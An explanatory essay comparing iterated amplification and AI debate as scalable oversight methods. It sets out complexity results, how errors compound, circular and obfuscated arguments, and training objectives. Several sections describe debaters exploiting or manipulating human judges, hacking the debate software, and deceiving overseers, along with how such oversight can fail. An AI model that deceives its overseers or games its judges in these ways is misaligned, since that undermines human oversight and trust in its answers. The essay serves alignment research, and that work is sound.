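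Very deep recursion may favour amplification. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger proves that amplification reaches PSPACE by having H carry out one step of a computation and pass the new state to X. The follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raises the result to EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and leaves debate at PSPACE. EXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. The two schemes therefore seem to match only if amplification is limited to a polynomial number of levels.

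#### What perfect play leaves out

Hubinger notes that even if the judge is reliable and the models play perfectly, the judge may be unable to confirm an answer herself. She can trust the answer only if she knows that the model is optimal.

Like Lechner and colleagues, one reader of Hubinger's post started from the limits of physical computers. He argued that if no real model can play these games perfectly, an argument that perfect play is safe doesn't show that any real model is safe. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know the goal of a training method, even if no model reaches it. He also doubted that complexity classes describe people well. He can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P, but he can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though such puzzles are hard in general.

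The reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but the theorem doesn't settle the practical question of whether a model that plays well but imperfectly will usually be right or occasionally be badly wrong.

### How errors add up

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the question of how to limit the error of oversight methods. The shape of the tree greatly affects this error.

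Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others. Amplification counts the primes among 1,024 numbers by adding 1,023 pairs of counts. If any mistake makes the total wrong, the chance of a correct total is 0.999<sup>1,023</sup>, or about 36%, even if every number at the bottom is classified correctly. The destination tournament also has 1,023 comparisons, but most of them are between places that would lose later anyway. The best destination has to win only its own 10 comparisons, so its chance of coming first is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 99%.

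The table compares these results with debates in which both sides play perfectly and only the judge makes mistakes. In the debate about a count, the judge checks one sum in each round and one number at the end.

| Procedure | Steps that must go right, 1,024 items | Chance of success | Steps that must go right, 1,048,576 items | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, adding up a count | 1,023 | 36% | 1,048,575 | Almost zero |
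| Amplification, tournament | 10 | 99.0% | 20 | 98.0% |
| Debate about a count | 11 | 98.9% | 21 | 97.9% |
| Debate about the best destination | 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 99.9% |

Debate does far better on the number of steps because the judge never performs most of them. But random errors are the easiest kind to reduce. If three people attempt each addition independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. The total, which takes 1,023 additions, is then right 99.7% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggest that several judges could decide a debate by majority vote too.

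Voting doesn't help if people consistently make the same mistake, and an opponent can search for such mistakes. Suppose the judge always gets the same 0.1% of destination pairs wrong, scattered at random. Alice opens with the best destination, and Bob can look through the other 1,023 for one the judge would wrongly prefer. The chance that there is none is 0.999<sup>1,023</sup>, so Alice's correct answer is safe only 36% of the time. The tournament still succeeds 99% of the time, because nobody chooses the best destination's opponents to exploit the judge.

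The wide search that makes the debate short therefore also makes it sensitive to the judge's consistent mistakes. Alice may be able to correct the judge if the debate continues, as she does with the passport in the vacation dialogue, but each correction adds a step.

A consistent human mistake can make both schemes give the wrong count. If people wrongly believe that 1,001 is prime, amplification will count 173 primes among the first 1,024 numbers instead of 172. In a debate, Alice can claim 173, let Bob lead the judge to 1,001, and win because the judge believes it is prime.

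### Claims that support each other

So far, every line of the tree has ended at something a person can check, but a line can also be circular. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in a discussion of Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020). In that proposal, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, while another tries to change her mind with arguments.

Shah's example uses two false statements, 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8, each of which follows from the other. To check the subtraction, H can ask X for 2 + 5, get 8, and conclude that the subtraction is right. She can check the addition in the same way. The mistake is obvious here, so Shah asks readers to imagine much longer equations, where H can confirm that one follows from the other but can't check either one by itself. He observed that the same thing can happen in amplification. Further training wouldn't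 correct X, because its answers already match the answers H gives with its help.

HCH has the same weakness. Suppose one person gets the question "What is 100 + 100?" and asks a second person for 2 × 100. The second asks a third for 100 + 100. The third has nobody left to ask and says 150, so the first person also reports 150. Adding more people doesn't help if they all keep rephrasing the question. Hubinger agreed that, unless the questions get smaller, HCH can have several *fixed points*, sets of answers that the procedure reproduces unchanged. If the people in this example passed the question back and forth forever, 150 and 200 would be equally stable answers, and chance during training could determine which one X learned.

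It is easy to make sure that arithmetic questions get smaller at each step. In prime counting, for example, each range is half as long as the one above it. Shah's main concern was that most questions have no such measure of size. It isn't clear whether a question about interest rates is smaller than one about the cost of a transit system, and a question about rates could easily lead back to one about costs.

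#### Whether debate handles circles better

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked whether debaters could defend claims in circles too. Shah said he had barely thought about it but leaned towards thinking debate could handle this. An opponent can see the whole path in the transcript and point out when a claim is being used to support itself. In amplification, a person lower in the tree may see only her own question and not know that someone above her has already asked it.

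A circular argument can also be too long to fit into the transcript. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a draw, since neither side could refute the other. He also expected that short debates could settle most important questions, and that a debater could beat a circular argument by saying early on that there wasn't enough time to decide the matter. Demski didn't see why these points should make anyone optimistic. Shah answered that the ability to expose short circles was at least one advantage over amplification, and that he had no settled view on how well debate would do overall. His comparison is convincing for short circles, but a draw would help little with long ones, because it doesn't reward the model for giving the true answer over a false one.

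Demski also questioned whether trusting HCH gives someone a reason to trust debate. The argument for this connection is that if HCH can work out an answer, an honest debater might use its tree to defend that answer, stating the answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent would have to attack one of the subanswers, and each attack would move the debate one level down the tree until it reached a leaf that the judge could check.

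This argument works only if the opponent has to stay inside the honest debater's tree. An opponent who can present a different argument may present a circular one, and the debate may follow it instead. Demski thought such arguments would break the link from HCH to debate, whereas amplification might still have a strong link because it tries to approximate HCH directly. Shah replied that the link gives little protection against circular arguments, since HCH itself can go wrong in this way. Both can be right, because amplification may follow HCH more closely and still inherit its circular answers.

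Another participant suggested deducting points from debaters for each step down the tree, as Barnes and Christiano do to prevent stalling. At 0.05 points a step, a debater who argued in a circle for 20 steps would lose as many points as a win earns. Shah objected that the honest debater might have to take those steps, and lose the points, to expose the circular argument. The participant answered that the honest debater can give a different answer and refuse to take the steps, because the judge shouldn't trust a disputed claim until someone has supported it.

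Demski found this promising, but he worried more about arguments that go on forever without repeating. Someone could defend 2 + 5 = 8 with 2 + 6 = 9, defend that with 2 + 7 = 10, and so on forever. The participant expected the charge to work here too, so that an answer with only endless support would lose to one with a finite tree and draw with one that had no support. The honest answer's tree would still have to be short enough for the debate to reach a leaf before time ran out.

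## What the models are trained on

A model learns only from its training signal, whatever the shape of the tree. In their basic forms, amplification gives the model a target answer for every question it practises on, while debate gives it one win or loss for a whole exchange. Irving and colleagues note that a designer can change either signal, for instance by using reinforcement learning in amplification, but the basic forms show most clearly what each signal does.

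### The two objectives

In amplification, the training program draws a question *Q*, and Amplify(X) produces an answer *A*. X gives every possible answer a probability, and supervised learning adjusts X to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

−log X(*A* | *Q*)

Here X(*A* | *Q*) is the probability X gave to the target answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. X writes its answers one symbol at a time, so the loss is a sum with one term per symbol, and reducing each term makes the target symbol more likely at that point.

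The average loss is lowest when X gives each answer the same probability as Amplify(X) does. X is therefore trained to match Amplify(X) even when Amplify(X) is wrong. For example, if a person working with X estimates the cost of a transit design at 420 million dollars and the true figure is 400 million, X lowers its loss by answering 420 million.

In debate, let *J*(*q*, *a*, *s*) be the chance that the judge picks Alice after reading the question *q*, the two answers *a* and the statements *s*. The objective is

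max<sub>Alice</sub> min<sub>Bob</sub> E[*J*(*q*, *a*, *s*)]

Alice's training raises her average chance of winning, and Bob's training lowers it. Nothing in the training compares her answer with what a person would have said. If every person would have said 420 million, she can still answer 400 million or 300 million, as long as she can defend the figure.

### How credit reaches a single statement

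After a debate, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning makes all the winner's statements more likely and all the loser's less likely, each by the same amount. If Alice makes four good statements and one misleading one and wins, all five become more likely. The misleading one becomes less likely only over many debates, and only if Alice loses more often when she uses it.

Suppose a statement raises Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Telling this effect apart from luck takes about 800 debates with the statement and 800 without it. If the same statement were part of a target answer in amplification, X would start learning it from the first example.

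Designers usually reduce this noise by training a second network to predict the winner from an unfinished debate. If the network estimated Alice's chance of winning at 90% before her last statement and she then lost, training strongly discourages that statement. Irving and colleagues mention such helper networks when they consider whether learning to debate wastes a model's capacity. Ordinary reinforcement learning often requires a helper network too, which is discarded after training, so devoting resources to an opponent that exists only during training is not unusual.

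Debate trains the models on the judge's final verdict rather than on how far each statement moves the judge. This makes the training signal noisier, but it avoids rewarding objections that don't hold up. In the vacation debate, grading each statement separately would reward Alice for objecting that the passport won't arrive in time, even though Bob refutes her in the next statement.

In amplification, the training target is available immediately, but it depends on X's current answers and doesn't show which of them was wrong. If H adds up five cost estimates and one is far off, X trains on the wrong total. The total improves only after X gets better at the question that produced the bad estimate.

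### When the human is slightly wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, represents a person as a probability distribution over the answers she might give to a question. Sampling enough answers removes the randomness, but not the errors she makes every time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors.

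In amplification, a systematic error becomes part of the training target. Suppose people always add a 5% safety margin when they combine cost estimates, although the estimates already include one. The total is 5% too high after one level, 28% after five, and 63% after ten. Nothing in the training searches for the questions where the error is largest.

In debate, a judge's small errors often make no difference, because the verdict depends only on which side is ahead. A judge who overestimates every cost by 5% will still pick the right design if one costs half as much as the other. But training teaches debaters to exploit the errors that do matter. Suppose a liar has 20 ways to argue for a false answer. Even after hearing the best reply, the judge accepts each of the first 19 arguments 5% of the time and the last one 60% of the time. A liar who picks at random wins about 8% of debates. Reinforcement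 learning makes the last argument more common because it wins most often, so the liar's success rate climbs toward 60%.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which examines plans to have AI agents do safety research, describes the same effect more generally. Optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Adding judges helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three judges vote independently and the majority decides. If all three fall for the liar's best argument 60% of the time, the liar wins 65% of debates. If one judge falls for it 60% of the time and the other two 5% of the time, the liar wins 6%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Voudouris and colleagues concluding that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries may reduce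 the risk.

### Whether imitation is safer

Basic amplification seems safer than debate because the model X learns to copy answers that people, or a model of people, have put together, and is not rewarded for finding answers that people like. Hubinger hopes that this leaves people as the only source of optimisation in the system, provided that they follow careful instructions.

In the 2018 discussion, Irving agreed that amplification mostly seems less adversarial than debate because it uses supervised learning. But he said that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely very heavily on this. He argued that anyone who bases the case for safety on supervised learning can't also claim that amplification has no bad *global minima*. A global minimum is a version of the model with the lowest possible loss, and a bad one would match its training answers perfectly and still be dangerous. Relying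 on the training method means assuming that it won't find such a model, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

Imitation can also bring back the danger it was meant to avoid. In Christiano's decomposition of codebreaking, every training step is supervised learning, yet X ends up producing whatever scores best.

#### Christiano's objections

Christiano raised two objections to pure imitation in the same discussion, both about tasks with a very large number of possible answers.

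Imitating a person exactly is generally harder than doing the task. A model that has to design a good bus route can choose any of several good ones, but to imitate a planner exactly, it has to predict which route she would choose and how she would word her report.

If X can't imitate its target exactly, an approximate imitation may lose the qualities that made the target worth imitating. Christiano's example is a robot that approximately imitates the movements needed to pick up a glass. If its hand is always two centimetres too far to the left, the imitation is close by most measures, but the robot misses the glass. In amplification, the target is a person working with several copies of X, and Christiano expected that X would never have enough capacity to imitate this exactly.

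He also saw a problem with models that write an answer piece by piece, because predicting the next piece can be harder than producing a whole answer. Suppose the target answer is a very large number followed by its two prime factors. A person can easily produce such an answer by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. During training, X sees the product and has to predict the factors. For a large enough number, no known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

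Christiano concluded that amplification needs either a better method of imitation or some reinforcement learning. The only reason he saw to avoid reinforcement learning was that the overseer might find it hard to understand an answer well enough to reward it properly. But he thought every approach would have to solve this problem, so he saw no advantage in avoiding reinforcement learning.

Hubinger describes a version in which X learns to give answers that a person, with X's help, approves of. X can then produce ideas that no person would have had, but it can also learn to give answers that only sound good. In a footnote, Hubinger suggests that the person could score X's answer by how close it is to what she would have said before seeing it. This would train X to imitate her again, so Christiano's objections to imitation would still apply.

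Imitation is therefore a reasonable safeguard on questions where X can copy people closely, but a much weaker one on the hardest questions, where Amplify(X) is furthest ahead of X and a close copy is least likely.

### The risks of training to win

#### Persuasion

Irving and colleagues admit that training a powerful AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) also states that debate training by definition encourages a model to persuade the judge "rather than 'be honest'".

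Irving and colleagues reply that other reinforcement-learning systems also learn to fool their reward functions, so the problem isn't specific to debate. They also found that their first attempts to make debate less adversarial seemed to make it worse. One idea was to reward both debaters when both are honest, but the debaters could cooperate on consistent lies because nobody can define honesty in advance.

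Suppose each debater gets a point if the judge thinks both are honest. If Bob notices Alice lying, he can get his point by staying quiet and could lose it by starting a dispute. In a zero-sum game, exposing the lie can turn his loss into a win.

Some evidence suggests that having an opponent makes a model less likely to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a single model trained on an AI judge's scores became less accurate while its scores kept rising, and debate training reduced this problem. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes judge exploitation as an open challenge.

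A much stronger debater might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to do this, so they suggest keeping statements short to give the opponent a chance to warn the judge. They hope that trained debaters won't attempt such manipulation. But if debaters have stayed honest throughout training, the designer has no evidence that an opponent would stop a sudden attack.

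A debater could also attack the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever. The opponent would then have less reason to object, although it could still win the current debate by reporting the attack.

#### Cycles and nearly perfect play

Training against a pool of older opponents can stop honest debaters from forgetting how to catch lies, because it keeps lies in the training data. If one opponent in five comes from a stage when debaters lied half the time, a debater still meets a lie in at least 10% of its games. Irving and colleagues point out that other competitive games have the same stability problem, so any solution found for them can also be used in debate.

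Even if training is stable, no real debater will play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play almost perfectly won't try to mislead the judge, even if they sometimes miss arguments, but call this hope "far from a solid argument".

Irving added in the 2018 discussion that if both debaters open with the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. The important questions are what happens when their answers are slightly off, and whether both might settle on the same slightly wrong answer. For example, both could say that a transit design costs 410 million dollars when the true figure is 400 million. Bob could switch to 400 million, but he gains nothing if the judge can't tell which figure is better. The outcome also depends on how the judge weighs a better answer against a flaw in the other side's argument. Irving expected that a better understanding of such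 debates would lead to better instructions for judges.

#### Losing debaters who gamble

A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight that worsens the expected final score but gives some chance of winning, because only winning counts. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to take similar risks when they are losing. A debater might lie, or might search for a subtle argument that could prove important, which would be useful.

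Suppose the judge can give Alice any score from −1 to 1, and Bob gets the opposite score. Alice is behind and will finish with −0.2 if she continues honestly. If she tries a misleading argument, she has a 20% chance of finishing with 0.3 and an 80% chance of finishing with −0.8. The misleading argument is better if only winning counts, because honesty gives her no chance of winning. But it averages −0.58, so honesty is better if the score itself counts. Irving and colleagues suggest this kind of scoring but note that it needs more information from the judge than a choice of winner.

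#### Scoring probabilities

Win-or-lose payoffs cause a similar problem when debaters state probabilities. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a debater who dishonestly says 99.99% usually beats one who honestly says 98%. Logarithmic scoring instead gives the honest debater the higher expected score.

| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average score |
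|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.0202 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The averages weight the two outcomes by 0.98 and 0.02. The dishonest debater gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false.

The same reasoning works for any probability. If the true chance is *p* and a debater states *r*, the average score is

*p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*)

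The slope of this expression is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* = *p*. The average score is highest there, so a debater does best by stating the true chance. To keep the game zero-sum, the designer can give each debater their own score minus the opponent's. The honest debater then gains an average of 0.086 per claim.

This advantage comes entirely from rare cases. A batch of 50 independent claims has a 36% chance of being all true, in which case the dishonest debater would score higher. Training has to average over several hundred claims before the honest debater reliably scores higher.

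Barnes and Christiano also adjusted the rules for claims that depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but can't tell which. If he gives each a 50% chance and the judge treats them as independent, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. They therefore have debaters state each probability assuming that the other side's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

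#### Unequal players

Self-play gives both debaters the same skill, but one may still have information about its own plans that the other can't see. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's *activations*, the numbers its network computed while producing earlier statements. They say this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The program would have to treat the shared activations as fixed, because otherwise training could teach Alice to shape hers to disrupt Bob's replies.

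Debaters of equal skill can still be much stronger than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who studied four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

### Hubinger's comparison

In his 2020 overview, Hubinger asks four questions about each scheme: what the objective rewards, what the trained model may come to pursue, how much training costs, and how capable the result can be. He discusses them without giving scores. He also adds safeguards to both schemes. In amplification, a person with help from an earlier version of the model regularly inspects the current one for deception. In debate, the debaters can inspect each other's internals and report what they find to the judge.

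Hubinger finds amplification's objective easier to analyse. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, which consists only of people, although they could still follow a harmful policy by accident or on purpose. Perfect debate leads to whatever is most likely to win, and he considers it a very open question whether that is honest advice. For example, a true answer with many parts could be harder to defend than a simple false one, though cross-examination might help.

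A model can also do well on its objective while pursuing something else. Hubinger worries most about a model that deceives its overseers, and one of his proposed defences is to check that the model is *myopic*. A myopic model chooses each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, without regard to the output's later consequences. In amplification, X's replies affect the answers that X will later imitate. A model that cared about its future losses could give H simpler, less useful replies, because these might make H easier to predict.

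The same check is harder in debate, because a good statement has to influence a verdict several turns later. A designer could at most require that a debater care only about the current debate, which Hubinger says might be difficult to enforce. He also objects that the second debater has to defend an answer it doesn't believe. This objection applies only to versions that require different answers, and the version Irving and colleagues describe lets both debaters give the same one. His other concern, which applies more widely, is that debaters need examples of deception to learn how to find it in each other, but producing those examples seems to require deceptive models.

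Hubinger expects imitating human language to be a competitive way to train models for tasks that mainly need reasoning, but not for tasks such as fine motor control. Debate can draw on the success of self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. But those games don't need a person to decide who won, and using a model to predict the judge's verdicts could create its own safety problems. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* adds that the judge has to pick the right winner at every level of skill, from untrained debaters to superintelligent ones.

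Amplification can be no more capable than HCH, which may be unable to reproduce a flash of insight. For debate, Hubinger cites a proof that cross-examination lets a fast judge reach NEXP, a class even larger than PSPACE, though he adds that the practical benefit may be very small. Irving and colleagues are less worried about losing some ability, because people may not want to rely on a more powerful model that can't explain its answers, and may lose little by waiting for one that can.

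Hubinger also covers *recursive reward modelling*, a form of amplification in which people use the current model's help to train a reward function for the next one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* casts doubt on whether either this method or debate can supply a good training signal for hard-to-check research, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose the odds of a conclusion start even, and five studies each favour it by 2 to 1. If the studies are independent, the combined odds are 32 to 1, or about 97%. If all five analysed the same data in the same way, the odds are only 2 to 1, or about 67%. In amplification, H would have to ask whether the studies overlap and then decide how much to discount them. In debate, Bob could point out the overlap, but the judge would still have to decide how much it matters.

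## Errors that neither side can locate

An opponent can steer a debate toward a false step only if it can work out which step is false. In the debate about primes below 1,024, Bob could do this because he knew that 1,001 is composite. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. When people debated physics puzzles in their experiments, the honest debater could know that a conclusion was wrong without being able to say where the long argument for it had failed. They called this kind of argument an *obfuscated argument*, and none of their rule changes dealt with the problem.

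### A number that nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, because the best primality tests don't have to find a factor. But no known method can factor it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Suppose that Alice claims the number is prime. She picks a number *X* and makes two statements:

1. There is no prime factor below *X*.
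2. There is no prime factor from *X* upward.

Alice only has to cover numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. One of her two statements is therefore false. Bob knows this because he has run the primality test, but he doesn't know which statement is false. Whichever statement he challenges, Alice can split its range in two and make the same kind of claim again.

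Narrowing the whole range to a single number takes about 1,024 halvings, so the debate is fairly short. But if Bob could reliably choose the right half each time, he would end up factoring RSA-2048. If he guesses, his chance of ending at the factor is about 1 in 2<sup>1,024</sup>.

Bob can also present his own argument, using the test result and a proof that the test never mistakes a prime for a composite. Alice can then answer, as he did, that one of the steps must be wrong because her own argument is good, but that she can't tell which.

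Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If a capable opponent finds no error in the proof, there probably isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor means very little. The judge could learn to distrust any argument that depends on factoring. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because they had no feature that so obviously marked them as suspect.

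### Why the judge can't tell the difference

An obfuscated argument fails because of a few false steps, but it is too long to search for them. Neither debater knows where those steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Suppose an argument needs all 1,000 of its steps to be true, but one is false. Bob, the honest critic, can't tell which one, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the debate ends at a random step, the judge will find that step correct 999 times out of 1,000. In an honest argument of the same length, she would find it correct every time, but a dishonest critic could raise the same doubt about it. The scoring rule for probabilities favours the honest debater on average in both cases, but in the false argument that advantage comes entirely from the one debate in 1,000 that reaches the error.

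The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano give two honest physics arguments that already had around 30 points with less than half the tree written out. The widest disagreement at the end of any branch was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater there, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

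The judge can't reject an argument just because the debater reached the conclusion another way. An expert may see the answer through shortcuts learned from experience, then have to build a much longer argument for someone who lacks that experience.

In the discussion of the report, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for calling an argument obfuscated would be hard to defend. After solving many physics problems, an expert might feel that one approach will get messy and another won't. That feeling can be reliable even when it gives the judge nothing to check.

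The evidence comes from a small set of physics questions. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. They also thought models might be better than people at using this strategy, so how often it occurs in human debates may not predict how often it occurs in debates between models.

### The limit for debaters with ordinary computing power

The result that debate can reach PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

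The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof, and Arthur checks it with a fast procedure that may use random choices. A yes-or-no problem belongs to MA if there is a checking procedure with these properties:

- When the correct answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length makes Arthur accept with a probability above 2/3.
- When the correct answer is no, every proof of that length makes him accept with a probability below 1/3.

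Arthur can reduce his error by repeating the check and taking the majority result. NP is the special case in which he needs no random choices and makes no mistakes.

In debate, the proof is an argument that the judge can understand. It must be short enough to write out in full, or robust enough that checking random steps will probably reveal any flaw. Debate could still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

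This is a serious restriction if a model has learned to answer a question through pattern recognition, because the model's own calculation may be short while the version a person can follow is enormous. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no human-readable justification that is small or robust enough. They point out that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident of something but cannot write an argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

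### The same problem in amplification

In amplification, the equivalent is a decomposition tree that contains questions the model can't answer. In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's report, a researcher on the 2020 project explained that such a tree can look just like a good one that gives the right answer. Telling them apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

Suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. She asks X whether there is a factor in the lower half of the range of possible factors, then asks the same about the upper half. X says no both times, and H validly infers that the number is prime. Her conclusion is false because one of X's answers is wrong, and she has no way to check them.

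Training might not expose the error either, because randomly drawn questions would almost never reach the factor, just as they rarely reach 1,001. Saying "I don't know" would be better, but X has to learn when to say it from examples that come from its own earlier answers.

This can happen without anyone trying to deceive H. She may choose a split that looks sensible without knowing which subquestions X can't answer. Amplification removes the debater's motive to choose a misleading split, but it still needs a way to recognise one.

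### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of the 2020 report suggested that both debaters could write their full arguments at the start and then quote each other's weak points. One of the researchers replied that people would probably run debate much like this in practice, although it couldn't solve problems beyond the complexity class MA. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a formal version and proves how much computation it requires.

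The simplest protocol, like the prime count, has one long statement and one objection. Alice writes out every step of a computation, including her prediction of each human judgement it needs. Her answer stands unless the human finds a mistake in the one step that Bob disputes.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later article on the theory, gives the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions might tell Alice to find the studies, exclude any with clear flaws, and combine the results of the rest. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, perhaps for hundreds of studies. In the debate, a person judges only the one study that Bob disputes. Alice could also write the plan herself, as long as she justifies every step in the same way.

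Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this *doubly-efficient debate* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. If the original computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps in their main protocol for fixed human judgements. For a million-step computation, log *T* is about 20 in base 2, so the honest debater needs some multiple of 20 million steps. The number of questions for the human stays constant as *T* grows. These limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

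Obfuscation fails here because Bob can inspect the whole argument. A person could judge each step, and under the model's assumptions Bob can predict those judgements. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, Alice would have to write out a division for every possible factor, which she can't do. If she left some out, Bob could point to the gap.

#### When people's answers vary

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to judgements that have only a certain probability of being yes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* sets out the steps of this version:

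1. Alice states the probability of a yes at the current step.
2. Each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The program adds them and keeps only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, she records a yes. Otherwise, she records a no.
4. Bob may dispute the probability. The judge then collects many independent answers to that one question and compares the share of yeses with Alice's figure.

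Adding the two numbers prevents either debater from controlling the outcome, because the result is random as long as one number is random and independent of the other.

The number of answers the judge must collect depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors, but not on *T*. Let *K* be a number such that a small shift in every human probability changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much. The protocol sets *m* = 150*K*, rounded up, and takes 192*m*<sup>2</sup> log 100 samples. With *K* = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. With *K* = 10, it is about 2 billion. Constants in proofs like this are usually far larger than anyone would need in practice.

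### Why recursion fails again

Writing everything out may be impossible when the model relies on shortcuts it has learned. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, and computer scientists generally expect one kind of computer to be able to imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be far too much. If the slowdown is quadratic, Alice has to write out a trillion steps for a million steps of the model's reasoning.

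Debaters might avoid this by expanding only the part they disagree about. Suppose that Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each relies on a shortcut that expands into 1,000 steps a person can judge. The full version has a million steps. A two-level debate would go as follows:

1. Alice writes her 1,000 steps.
2. Bob picks the one he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands it into 1,000 smaller steps.
4. Bob picks one of these, and the human checks it.

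Alice writes 1,000 steps, then expands the one Bob picks into 1,000 more, for a total of 2,000 instead of a million. This works if Bob knows which of the first 1,000 steps is wrong. But the debaters' shortcuts don't answer every question, so a debater may not know some of the answers. Alice can fill an argument with such questions and answer them all anyway, getting one wrong. Bob can then find the error only by expanding every step, which again takes a million steps.

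#### Testing whether Alice knows the answers

The same article suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, he could secretly choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor. If she gives a wrong answer, he can prove it because he knows the factors. If she admits she doesn't know, that casts doubt on her claim to know the factors of other numbers of that size.

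Bob needs a way to create a problem together with its solution, and Alice mustn't be able to tell his problem from the ones in the debate. This isn't always possible. For example, a *cryptographic hash function* turns its input into an output that nobody can predict without computing it. If the task is to find an input that leads to a fixed, very rare kind of output, Bob can only get a solution by solving the task himself. But if any output can be the target, he can choose an input, compute its output, and ask Alice to find an input that produces it.

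A reader asked why the fresh copy of Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" in the test and still claim to know the answer in the real debate. The reply was that Bob would need to show that the two problems were about equally hard, and that nobody had found a useful way to define equal difficulty.

The discussion also left open how common the problem is. One participant thought that spreading the doubt over many steps might be possible only in special cases that people could learn to recognise. Another replied that mild forms are common. For example, when Alice is asked for the best of something, she can offer the best she has found so far while knowing that more work might find a better one. Bob can often win these cases by doing a little more work. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress between knowing nothing about the answer and having it.

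### Making the opponent estimate instead

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025, changes the debaters' roles. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks it into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. Alice then has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the false step, Alice can't show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

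Code review is a rough analogy. Bob may be unable to find the bug in a large program, but he can often say which parts are likely to have bugs and give a low probability that they are correct until Alice supplies enough tests.

#### The moves and the score

The debate has *d* rounds, followed by a human judgement:

1. Alice answers yes or no to the top question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
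2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This lets him say, for example, that exactly one of them is false but that he doesn't know which.
4. The program draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities. It then works out whether the claim above would be true.
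5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the next round is about Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After the last round, the human judges the remaining claim directly.

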